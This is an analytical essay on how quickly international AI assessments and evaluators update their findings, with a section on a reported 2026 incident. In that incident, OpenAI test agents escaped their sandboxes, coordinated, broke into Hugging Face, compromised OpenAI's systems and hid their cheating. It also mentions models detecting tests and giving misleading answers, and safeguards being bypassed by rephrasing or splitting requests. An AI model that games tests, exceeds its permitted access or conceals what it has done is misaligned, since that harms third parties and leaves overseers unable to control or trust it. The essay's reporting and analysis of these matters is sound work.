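The first Key Update covers AI progress in mathematics, programming, scientific research and autonomous work, and what this progress means for biological risks, cyberattacks, employment and the oversight of AI models. One of its examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025, up from less than 5% for those released in early 2024. The update also reports a small number of laboratory studies in which models detected that researchers were testing them and produced misleading answers.

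*International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers what developers and governments do about the risks. It reports that at least 12 companies had published plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It also reports that safeguards remained weak. Attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, which means giving a model an input that gets round its safeguards, still succeeded about half the time.

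Together, the two updates revisited all three parts of the first edition: capabilities, risks and risk management. Each is about a tenth as long as a full edition, so they omit a lot. None of the first update's highlights concerns privacy, copyright, bias or the environment. The second update deferred societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to the 2026 edition, which covers it.

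The same government-nominated panel gave technical feedback on both updates, but they otherwise seem to have had a much lighter review than a full edition. The acknowledgements list five people who commented on the first update and three who commented on the second, while the 2026 edition lists 48 organisations and 71 individual reviewers. The acknowledgements may be incomplete, because the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) mentions four Australian organisations that contributed. Still, the team published both updates within six weeks, which left little time for outside comments.

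Without any update, the newest evidence on capabilities would have averaged an estimated eight months old over the year between the two editions. If the evidence in the first update was two months old when it appeared, that average falls to about five and a half months. The average age for risk management evidence falls only to about six months, because the second update came out ten weeks before the next full edition.

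### Which governments backed the second edition

For the first edition, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The panel list for the 2026 edition has the same organisations and countries, except the United States. It still includes China, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia.

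The usual description of the panel obscures this change. The organisers refer to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate because 29 countries and three organisations make 32 in total. BISI, however, takes the phrase to mean more than 30 countries plus the three organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a web summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), gives the number of countries as 29.

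It is unclear why the United States is missing, or when it left. Both Key Updates still referred to 30 countries in the autumn of 2025, so either the American government dropped out in the last weeks before publication or the Key Updates repeated an old number.

Even the other 29 did not accept the report's findings by backing it and nominating panel members. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. American experts and companies took part without their government. Several writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft.

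### Objections to the model

The most common complaint about a report like this is that governments can ignore it, since it binds nobody and makes no policy recommendations. Before the India summit, Bengio expected the summit to produce no treaty, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), but he argued that governments can also coordinate informally and that such meetings help.

Like the AI report, IPCC reports do not oblige governments to act, but governments have accepted their summaries. A minister who dislikes a finding in the AI report can truthfully say that her government never agreed to it. This is a weakness in a negotiation, because the delegates would have to settle the facts again. It matters less to an official who only needs to know what AI models can do.

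A government can easily withhold its support from the report, as the United States did, but the second edition still came out on time. Under the IPCC's rules, a government that objects can keep taking part and delay everyone, as the dispute over the seventh cycle has shown. The American absence still matters more than most, because it leaves the report weakest in the country where it could have the most effect. Many of the companies that build frontier AI are American, and their own government can do more than any other to regulate them.

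Another worry is that the experts will run out of time. Most of the writers have posts at universities or research institutes. The first Key Update names 16 people in its writing group and the second names 11, besides the two lead writers. All of them also contributed to the 2026 edition. The second update came out less than a week before that edition's evidence cut-off, so its writers must have been working on both at once.

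The overlap probably saved effort, because the writers could reuse material from the updates in the full edition. It may also explain why both updates appeared in the four months before the second edition and apparently none has appeared in the ten months since. If so, the Key Updates were early instalments of the next edition and depended on a team already working on it. Regular updates throughout the year would need people whose main job is to produce them.

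Bengio's time is limited too, because he also co-chairs the United Nations panel. In September 2026 the panel presented a report on AI agents and the risk of losing control of them, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The report covered the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, an attack that would have been an obvious subject for a Key Update.

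More frequent reports may also go unread. In a statement carried by AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers "timely updates" ahead of the second edition. To keep up, officials had to read three publications in 16 weeks, the last 220 pages long. The Australian industry department reduced the first update to three findings and the second to two, which suggests that someone in government read them but that very little of the detail reaches a minister. A wiki article on the *International AI Safety Report* covers the October update and the February edition but omits the November update.

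Researchers use the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research priorities agreed by scientists from several countries, draws many of its proposals from the report. But Bengio and three of his senior advisers sit on the Consensus's 14-member steering committee, which weakens this evidence. It also shows only that researchers read the report, while the updates were meant mainly for policymakers. Better evidence would be a government decision that cites a Key Update and that officials could not have justified from the previous full edition.

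## How long the International AI Safety Report's findings stayed current

The newest evidence in an edition of the International AI Safety Report is, on average, about eight months old when someone consults it. This age matters more for some findings than for others, because some changed before the edition was published, while others are almost the same in every edition.

Most of the report's claims are levels, trends or structural statements. A level is a value measured at a given time, such as a test score. A trend is a direction or rate of change. A structural statement describes how AI, or research on it, generally works, for example that people can bypass a model's safeguards.

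### Ten claims and what overtook them

The table tracks ten claims from the first edition (January 2025), the first Key Update (October 2025) and the second edition (February 2026). "Up to" marks cases where an earlier result may already have made the claim out of date. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without a doctorate in the field usually get wrong, even with internet access.

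| Claim and publication | Date of evidence | What overtook it | Months | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model scores 70% on GPQA Diamond (Jan 2025) | Sep 2024 | Better results on science tests from OpenAI's o3, Dec 2024 | 3 | Level |
| Models from early 2024 score under 5% on Humanity's Last Exam (Oct 2025) | Early 2024 | 26%, Aug 2025 | about 18 | Level |
| AI agents do about as well as people given 30 minutes per task (Jan 2025) | Autumn 2024 | 50% time horizon of over two hours, Aug 2025 | up to 11 | Level |
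| 50% time horizon is just over two hours (Oct 2025, Feb 2026) | Aug 2025 | About five hours, Jan 2026 | up to 5 | Level |
| OpenAI rates the biological risk from its best model as "medium" (Jan 2025) | Sep 2024 | OpenAI treats GPT-5 as "High", Aug 2025 | up to 11 | Level |
| No reported cyberattack by AI alone from start to finish (Feb 2026) | Nov 2025 | Attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, Jul 2026 | up to 8 | Level |
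| Time horizon doubles every seven months (Feb 2026) | Mar 2025 | Every 131 days, counted from 2023, Jan 2026 | 10 | Trend |
| A few studies, mostly in laboratories, find models that recognise tests (Oct 2025) | Aug 2025 | Second edition finds this "more common", Nov 2025 | about 3 | Trend |
| People can get round safeguards (all three) | Dec 2024 | Nothing by Nov 2025 | over 11 | Structural |
| AI has had little effect on overall employment (Oct 2025, Feb 2026) | Aug 2025 | Nothing by Jul 2026 | over 11 | Structural |

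Five of the six levels lasted less than a year. The exception, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, can't have misled readers of the update, because Bengio and colleagues published the old and new scores together.

Three of the ten claims were already out of date when they were published. Before the first edition came out, OpenAI's o3 had done better on science tests than the edition reported, as Bengio warned in his opening note. METR's January 2026 figures superseded the second edition's time horizon and doubling time a few days or weeks before publication, and that edition has no comparable note.

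### Scores that are not like for like

The first edition gives GPQA Diamond scores of 33% for GPT-4 in June 2023, 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% for o1-preview in September 2024. The second edition gives over 80% for the leading models. The smaller gain after 2024 is weak evidence that progress slowed, because scores can't exceed 100% and o1-preview had already matched people with doctorates in the relevant fields. The conditions also changed, since part of o1-preview's gain came from writing out long intermediate reasoning, which took more computing power per question than its predecessors used.

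The reported figures for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, are inconsistent. Bengio reported that the best system's success rate had risen from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues put the best models at almost 0% at the beginning of 2024, 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025. Combining the two series would make AI appear to have got worse at programming in the autumn of 2024. The figures probably differ because the earlier series used the best combination of a model and the software built around it, while Epoch AI, the source of the later series, tested models under more uniform conditions.

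Some of the improvement may also come from memorisation. The October update cites an analysis in which models' output matched the wording of SWE-bench Verified problems by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. It also cites a finding by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the official chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are probably wrong, which means a model could lose marks for answering correctly.

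AI's progress in mathematics doesn't show in the percentage scores because the test changed. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Ten months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved a gold-medal score on the Olympiad itself, a far harder exam, by solving five of its six problems (also about 83%).

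Progress in autonomous work is the hardest to follow through the series because the measure changed. The first edition reports that AI agents completed nearly 40% of 77 tasks, and compares this with the share that people completed when they had 30 minutes for each. The later publications use the time horizon, which METR introduced after that edition. Bengio and colleagues gave a 50% horizon of 40 minutes for January 2025. It rose to over two hours that August and, on METR's chart of May 2026, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Some of the second, eightfold rise may come from METR's larger task set, and 16 hours is at the limit of what that set can measure.

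### What a trend adds to a level

The trends in the table stayed current no longer than the levels did, but a reader can use even a slightly wrong trend to correct an old level.

Suppose an official consulted the October update in May 2026, when its evidence on the time horizon was nine months old. If she had taken the reported figure as current, she would have put the horizon at two hours. If she had assumed that it doubled every seven months, she would have estimated about five hours. The update also reports that the horizon was 18 minutes a year earlier, which implies a doubling roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, she would have estimated about eight hours. If we take METR's 16 hours at face value, this last estimate is too low by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of eight for the reported figure.

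In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues used the slower rate. They put the 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes and projected tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. At their rate, the horizon would reach four hours after three doublings, or 21 months, around the middle of 2027. According to Naam, it reached four hours in early 2026, more than a year earlier.

The same edition warned that test tasks omit much of what makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information and limited resources. This warning has held up better than the projection. Naam's estimate for real tasks at OpenAI, published nine months later, was only about 16 minutes at the same success rate.

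The series' estimate of annual growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train the largest models, changed much less, from fourfold in the first edition to fivefold in the second. But the difference compounds over time. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold growth by about 3,000. The second edition gives the 3,000-fold figure for 2030 in one place and a 125-fold figure in another, apparently because the smaller number covers only three years of growth. Readers who need a projection are safer calculating it from the annual rate.

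In January 2025, Bengio reported only modest advances in abilities relevant to losing control of AI, including finding ways to evade human oversight. By the second edition, it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. The edition gives no rate for this trend, so readers can't extrapolate it, but the finding affects how far to trust every score in the table. A model that behaves differently during a test may be more capable than its score shows, and developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

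### Statements that lasted

In the first edition, Bengio wrote that no combination of techniques could fully resolve established harms such as scams and privacy violations. The October update added that many safeguards against biological misuse fail if a user claims to be doing legitimate research. By February 2026, attacks on safeguards had become harder, but users could still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

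The general finding that people can get round companies' filters stayed true as the filters improved because it doesn't specify how much skill or time an attack needs. The Geneva principles on autonomous weapons have lasted for a similar reason. But a minister deciding whether a company's filters are good enough needs more specific findings about how often attacks succeed and who can carry them out.

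The employment findings lasted for a different reason. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that overall jobs and wages had changed little, though employment might be falling among young workers in jobs that use AI heavily. The second edition reports much the same, and the evidence the United Nations panel cited in July 2026 was still mixed. But research on employment is slow, so a finding can stay unchanged for a year either because employment hasn't changed or because researchers haven't measured the change yet.

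Claims about what AI cannot do go out of date just as reported capability levels do, though they are easily mistaken for more lasting findings. The first edition listed three things that most experts agreed AI could not do: perform useful robotic work such as housework, consistently avoid false statements, and independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming. The second edition still listed all three. Three months later, METR estimated that AI could complete self-contained tasks that take people at least 16 hours, or two working days, with a 50% success rate. This cast doubt on the third claim, at least for tasks of that kind and at that success rate.

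The claims about cyberattacks changed in the same way. When writing on the first edition ended in December 2024, no published AI system had broken into a real network on its own. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. The second edition could still state that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. By July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face.

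The negative claim therefore held for about 19 months before it failed. "Not yet" would have given readers little idea of how close the change was, and the 80–90% figure was a much better warning. An assessment that reports that AI can't yet do something would be more useful if it also gave the nearest measured level, as the second edition did here.

### What the October update corrected before the India summit

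The India summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, 13 days after the second edition came out. That edition included the corrections from the October update, so even without the update, all the first edition's claims in the table would have been corrected before the summit.

The update gave officials newer findings for the 111 days between its publication on 15 October and that of the second edition on 3 February. Governments had to prepare for the summit in that time, and the first edition was still the only full report they had. In a statement carried by AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the update "a bridge" to the full report. It replaced outdated findings on mathematics, science, programming, autonomous work and biological risk, and added the studies of models that recognise when they are being tested.

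The update was published before the report of the largely automated intrusion, which appeared in November. Until the second edition, the series' most recent assessment of cyberattacks was that AI still had significant weaknesses in carrying out whole attacks without human guidance. That remained true, but it didn't reflect how little of the work humans had done in at least one case.

By the time of the summit, the time horizons in both publications were too low. The second edition gave a horizon of just over two hours. METR's best figure in January was about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month of the summit, measured about 12. The update had corrected the figure from 2024, but the new figure was also too low, by a factor of two to six.

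Some claims from January 2025 have apparently not been corrected, because the second edition dropped their subjects. For example, the first edition found that researchers had seen no evidence of widespread privacy violations from general-purpose AI. In December 2026, two years after the writing ended, that was still the series' most recent finding on the subject. It is another "not yet" claim, so its age is a good reason to check it elsewhere before relying on it.

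### A decision that turned on a level

Policymakers may not need the latest scores. A law is unlikely to depend on whether a model answers 70% or 80% of a set of science questions. The structural findings already support much of what governments might want to do, such as requiring several layers of safeguards, collecting incident reports and strengthening critical infrastructure. These measures make sense whether the time horizon is two hours or 16, so waiting for the newest figure would only delay them.

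The objection does not hold for rules that take effect at a threshold. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe three such cases from 2025, all concerning the risk that AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its first use of that level, which requires stronger protection against theft of the model and restrictions on its use for weapons. OpenAI activated its "High capability" safeguards for the first time, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning under the company's own rules.

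These companies could not have used structural findings to decide when to act, because it was already true of their earlier models that AI can help with biology and that safeguards can fail. Test results, however, had changed. In one study, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In another, a model without the relevant safeguards substantially helped people with harmless tasks that stood in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials of this kind had found small effects or none, though with few participants.

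Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI could not base their decisions on test scores alone. Both lacked definitive evidence that their models could give novices meaningful help, and acted because they could not rule it out. They needed to understand the limits of testing, a structural finding that the first edition had already described, to decide what to do with an uncertain result. They also needed the result itself to know that their models were close enough to the threshold for the uncertainty to matter.

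The companies based these decisions on evidence about particular models, much of it from their own tests before release. Neither a yearly report nor a Key Update could have supplied that evidence in time. The report is more useful to a government deciding whether to make such safeguards compulsory. A minister who relied on the first edition in September 2025 would have believed that OpenAI still rated the biological risk from its best model as medium, although the company had released GPT-5 under its stricter safeguards in August. The October update corrected this about two months after GPT-5's release, whereas waiting for the second edition would have taken six months.

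## The United Nations scientific panel on AI: annual reports and short briefs

The United Nations has started a second international assessment of AI, which Yoshua Bengio also helps to lead. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish a broad report every year, with thematic briefs in between, each a short report on one development. The first brief came out ten weeks after the incident that prompted it.

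### What the General Assembly set up

The panel began as a recommendation in *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), a report by a body advising the UN secretary-general. The report described a "global governance deficit" in AI, where compliance is often voluntary. Its first recommendation was a group of scientific experts modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The group would publish an annual report, quarterly digests of research on particular themes, and reports on new risks as they arise.

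The General Assembly created the panel with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and don't represent a government or employer. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects to inform policy without prescribing it. Their remit excludes military uses, including the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva. The panel also briefs the Assembly on its work, as it did on 19 June 2026.

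The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss AI policy and the panel presents its report. Under the UN's proposed format, participants split into thematic discussions, with up to two running at once, and a government and another participant co-chair each one. Panel members can open a discussion by introducing the evidence.

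The panel's thematic briefs resemble the ad hoc reports that the advisory body wanted, but the quarterly digests it also wanted seem to have been dropped. This may not matter much, because the panel can write a brief whenever something important happens. If each digest had covered a different theme, a reader interested in only one could have waited years for an update.

### Seventeen months of preparation, four of writing

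| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body proposes a panel | September 2024 | – |
| General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
| Assembly appoints the members | February 2026 | 5.5 |
| First meeting | 3 March 2026 | under 1 |
| Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 4 |
| First Global Dialogue, in Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | under 1 |
| First thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | 2.5 |
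| First full report, for the dialogue in New York | May 2027 (planned) | about 8 |

About four-fifths of the time between the proposal and the preliminary report passed before the authors first met. The IPCC also spends a long time on each report before it has authors. The General Assembly, by contrast, had to create its panel only once, although it will have to appoint new members from time to time.

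Countries approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour. The panel includes two Americans, despite their government's opposition. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the panel, much as a few governments have blocked the IPCC's timetable.

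The report came out only five days before the Geneva dialogue, which left governments little time to prepare. The executive summary is available in the UN's six official languages, but the panel's *Preliminary Report* page offers the full text only in English and French.

A faster panel would not have helped assess AI's macroeconomic and environmental effects. Mila, which Bengio founded, notes that the report found the evidence on both too uneven for firm conclusions.

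The panel first met in March, so its newest evidence was probably no more than four months old at publication. With ten months until the next report, that evidence will be five to nine months old on average when someone consults the current one. The estimate for the International AI Safety Report was eight months.

### Revising its own findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its preliminary report that AI is moving so fast that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", and it promised to update the report throughout the year. In a press release, the panel (2026) described itself as a body "designed to move with the technology".

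The panel published its first brief as an "advance unedited version". It plans to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below. This is sensible, because a text that can change at any time is hard to cite in a negotiation unless delegates can point to a dated version. That brief is apparently the only one of the promised updates to the preliminary report to appear so far.

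### The break-in at Hugging Face

The brief covers the conduct of OpenAI's agents between May and July 2026. The most serious part, a break-in at another company, began four days after the Geneva dialogue. OpenAI had relaxed its models' usual safety restrictions to test how well they could solve difficult hacking problems. It ran many agents at once, each in a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and separate from the others. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

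The agents found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and gained access to the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, looking for information that would help them pass the test. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and tried to hide their cheating. No person directed the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX.

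| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in ended |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems | 6 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the break-in | 8 |
| Late August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish outside reviews | about 45 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 70 |

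The panel could have shortened only the last part of this delay, because about 45 of the 70 days passed before there was a detailed account to assess. The brief followed less than four weeks later.

An earlier brief would probably have been less accurate. In July, The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) described the attack as the work of two agents. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to strategies their developers did not want in order to solve hard tasks.

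At the rates used earlier, ten weeks is between a third and three-fifths of the time the AI time horizon takes to double. If the panel had held the incident for its next annual report, the delay would have been about ten months, or 1.4 to 2.5 doublings.

### What the brief added

According to the panel's page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel used disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It interpreted those findings and set them in a wider context, but did not conduct its own investigation of the incident.

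Its central argument is that misalignment, in which an agent pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, can get worse as AI models improve, because a more capable agent is better at reaching the wrong goal. Mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge usually become less common. Passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* present the Hugging Face case as misalignment because no developer had told the agents to cheat on the test and hide the evidence.

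The panel also defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* still used this definition in November. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but made no recommendations.

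Perhaps the most useful addition was the point that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for pooling reports across borders, and a company examining its own failure has little reason to raise it.

### Evidence from the company under investigation

The panel depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to reveal. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the investigations of the Hugging Face case and similar incidents as voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Companies were still deciding how, when and what to report as of 30 November, according to *AI Goes Off Script*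 (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

OpenAI has since promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. Its own teams will investigate each case and decide whether to publish it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company warned that the first six reports, released five days before the brief, are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. The panel therefore cannot use them to judge whether incidents are becoming more common, which is one of the things governments most need to know.

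Some critics think the panel also adopted the industry's way of describing the problem. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would address this by holding the company legally liable. They also object that the panel treated the agents' generated text as evidence of motives, for instance when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

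A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that if these investigators concentrate on how the models behaved, they may end up building the company's defence for it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already criticised the preliminary report along similar lines, though he approved of a passage that names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

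The panel addressed OpenAI's part in the incident. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation. In the brief, it traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. A model can be misaligned and its developer negligent at the same time. The critics' concern about liability is more persuasive when it is about evidence, because a court would want to know what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, and a panel working quickly from voluntary disclosures is unlikely to find that out.

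### How governments used the brief

The panel released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed it the same day and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

It is harder to find a decision that the brief changed. On the day it appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration on keeping AI under human control, but they must have settled most of the wording before they could read the brief. The American inquiries concern the incident itself and do not seem to depend on the panel's work. In November Guterres was still asking governments to begin talks on a common framework for AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

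So far, the brief seems to have given governments a shared account of the incident and some vocabulary. The result is modest, but it came while the incident was on their agenda, which would have been impossible with an annual report alone.

### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, who also works on the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bernhard Schölkopf also works on both assessments, as a panel member and as a listed adviser on the Second Key Update by Bengio and his team. Mila's staff help run the International AI Safety Report, and members of the Mila community contributed to the panel's preliminary report. These links are a further reason not to treat the two assessments as independent.

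The panel and the International AI Safety Report differ more in subject than in personnel. The report now covers only emerging risks, while the panel also examines education, agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. But the panel's first brief was about an emerging risk, so it served the same purpose as one of the report's Key Updates.

On subjects that both reports cover, staggering their publication gives readers more recent information. If the International AI Safety Report came out every February and the panel's report every May, the latest report would be 3.75 months old on average, compared with six months for a single yearly report. Publishing them six months apart would reduce the average to three months. The gain would be smaller if the second report mostly reused the evidence in the first. Some of the same people also work on both, and their time is limited.

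### Broad consensus and public alarm

The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" of the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point, so a single member cannot hold up the text. Members share more responsibility for the report than they would under the International AI Safety Report's process, where Bengio has the final say, but the arrangement is much looser than the IPCC's line-by-line approval. But readers cannot tell how many members doubted a particular finding.

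On the most disputed subject, human extinction, the panel recorded the disagreement without resolving it. Tucker and colleagues quote the brief, which notes that some experts consider extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. That is fair to both sides, and members can probably agree on it quickly, but it gives little help to a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention.

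Members have also differed in public over how alarmed to sound. At an event on the day the brief came out, Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, was asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing much. Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

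In July, both co-chairs had sounded more alarmed. Ressa called the risks to "our species" too high, and Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. These statements are compatible with what they said in September, so the difference seems to be more in tone than in findings. Barral's employer builds frontier AI and has an interest in calmer language, although that does not make her wrong.

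In February, Guterres promised "less hype, less fear" from the panel, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). But in its September press release, the panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Common Dreams put the word "unravelling" in its headline, and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) opened with it. Many people will have seen the warning without the brief's caveats about probability and timing.

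### Will universal membership slow the panel down?

All UN member states have a say in the panel's future through the General Assembly. They are all included because most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier AI themselves. Euronews (2026) reports that Guterres hopes the panel will let them take part in discussions on an equal footing, regardless of their technological capacity.

The IPCC's 195 member governments have slowed it mainly because they decide on outlines and dates by consensus. The UN panel is partly protected from such delays. The Assembly appointed its members by majority vote, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the yearly dialogue gives it a deadline that is hard to postpone. For now, universal membership seems unlikely to delay its reports much.

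Pressure for government approval could grow if the reports begin to matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that such bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and lose authority if the two are out of balance. Governments that find the panel's conclusions inconvenient may well ask to approve its summaries in the name of legitimacy. If the Hugging Face brief had gone through a final government review and approval session as long as the IPCC's in 2021, it would have been delayed by about two months, until late November, long after the leaders had left New York.

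## Continuous measurement by government institutes and independent evaluators

The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in took ten weeks, which is quick for an international assessment. Organisations that test AI models can publish faster because, instead of writing a report, they give each new model the same tasks and add its score to a published series. Three well-known series come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Epoch AI.

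### Who tests, and who reads the results

| | AISI | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Part of the British government | Nonprofit with about 30 staff | Research organisation |
| Series | Length of cyber tasks completed at 80% success | Length of software tasks completed at 50% and 80% success | One score calculated from many benchmarks |
| Access to models | Often before release, under voluntary agreements | Mostly public models, some before release | Mostly public models and published scores |
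| Main readers | Ministers, security agencies, developers | Researchers, investors, journalists | Forecasters, AI companies |

The British government founded AISI in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier models, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions built into a model's public version, test what it can do, and tell the developer what they find. AISI cannot approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.

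The Trends Report, first published in December 2025, makes no policy recommendations, but it includes some of the specific findings on safeguards that a minister needs. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours to find one for a later generation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every model they tested.

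METR's series has a much wider audience than most technical measurements. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing, and AI companies competing for the top score. METR gets most of its money from philanthropies. AI companies give it computing credits but no cash.

The series overlap, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it seems. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its values directly from METR, so comparing the two doesn't provide an independent check.

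### How soon results appear

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that will give the model tools. METR then does about 1,000 runs on the main tasks. The runs should take a day, but equipment fails and some tasks need repair. People then have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

The next table compares the release dates of six models with the dates on which METR added them to its chart.

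| Model | Released | Added to METR's chart | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |

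Since an evaluation takes at least a week or two, METR must have had access to the two models it reported on fastest before the public did. Between March 2025 and May 2026, it added models to its chart on 15 dates, or about once a month. With a typical lag of three weeks, the newest result on the chart was for a model released roughly six weeks earlier. By comparison, the newest evidence in the International AI Safety Report is eight months old on average.

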